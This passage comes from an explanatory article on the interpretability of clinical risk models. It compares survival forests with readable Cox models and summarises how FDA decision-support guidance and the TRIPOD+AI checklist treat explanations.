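Forest-wide importance scores suit auditing, which concerns what the model uses (question 1). *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* recommends checking whether features such as race or gender have disproportionately high importance, and comparing the main contributors to correct and incorrect predictions. An auditor can look at thousands of patients and knows what to search for. A doctor with one patient and a few minutes has neither advantage, which is probably why the heat maps of bones helped so little in the respiratory experiment.

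The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin goes further, arguing in a 2019 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that people making high-stakes decisions should use models they can read instead of trying to explain black-box models. She reasons that an explanation that matched a forest perfectly would be the forest itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong for some patients. She also argues that readable models are often just as accurate when the data have meaningful variables. The philosopher Thomas Grote compares three responses to opaque medical models and also finds designing them to be interpretable the most promising.

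In the heart failure study by Kok and colleagues, a Cox model with a short list of predictors ranked men by risk about as well as the forest did. Cinà and colleagues recommend a simple model wherever possible, and cite a readable model of stroke risk that matched the most accurate algorithms. But in simulations by Otieno and colleagues, tree-based methods predicted better when the Cox model's form was wrong, so a research team has to fit both and compare them.

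Readable models don't prevent errors at the bedside either. Ghassemi's talk cited an experiment in which people were less likely to catch obvious mistakes when they could see the formula behind a prediction. Readers of a Cox model's coefficients can also commit the Table 2 fallacy. The main advantage of a readable model is that a reviewer can check all of it and correct it, as Caruana's colleagues could with the rule about asthma.

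### What regulators and journals require

A 2016 US law exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that clinicians can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains this condition in its guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software*, revised in January 2026. Developers should describe in plain language the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how the algorithm works, the data behind it and the results of validation. The software should also show clinicians any relevant gaps in the patient's data. The guidance doesn't prescribe Shapley values or any other explanation method.

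Software is helped to avoid FDA regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis for its output. Cottin and colleagues reverse this rule when they write that the FDA's guidance makes interpretability necessary for certification as a device, and the FDA has authorized many devices that use opaque neural networks. The exemption does not cover software that analyzes medical images, so it would not apply to the models in the respiratory experiment. The experiment still gives reason to doubt that being able to review a model's basis lets clinicians catch its errors, because the clinicians could review what the biased models had used and mostly failed to notice the problem.

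TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, is a 27-item checklist for papers that develop or test prediction models, whether by regression or machine learning. Researchers should report where the data came from, how they chose the sample size and handled missing values, how they built the model, and how well it performs, with confidence intervals and results for important subgroups. They should also report what they did about fairness and give enough detail, such as the code, for others to make predictions with the model. No item requires importance scores or Shapley values, so a paper on a survival forest could meet the checklist without ranking its predictors. It would still have to report how accurate the predicted risks were, even if it included a Shapley chart for every patient.
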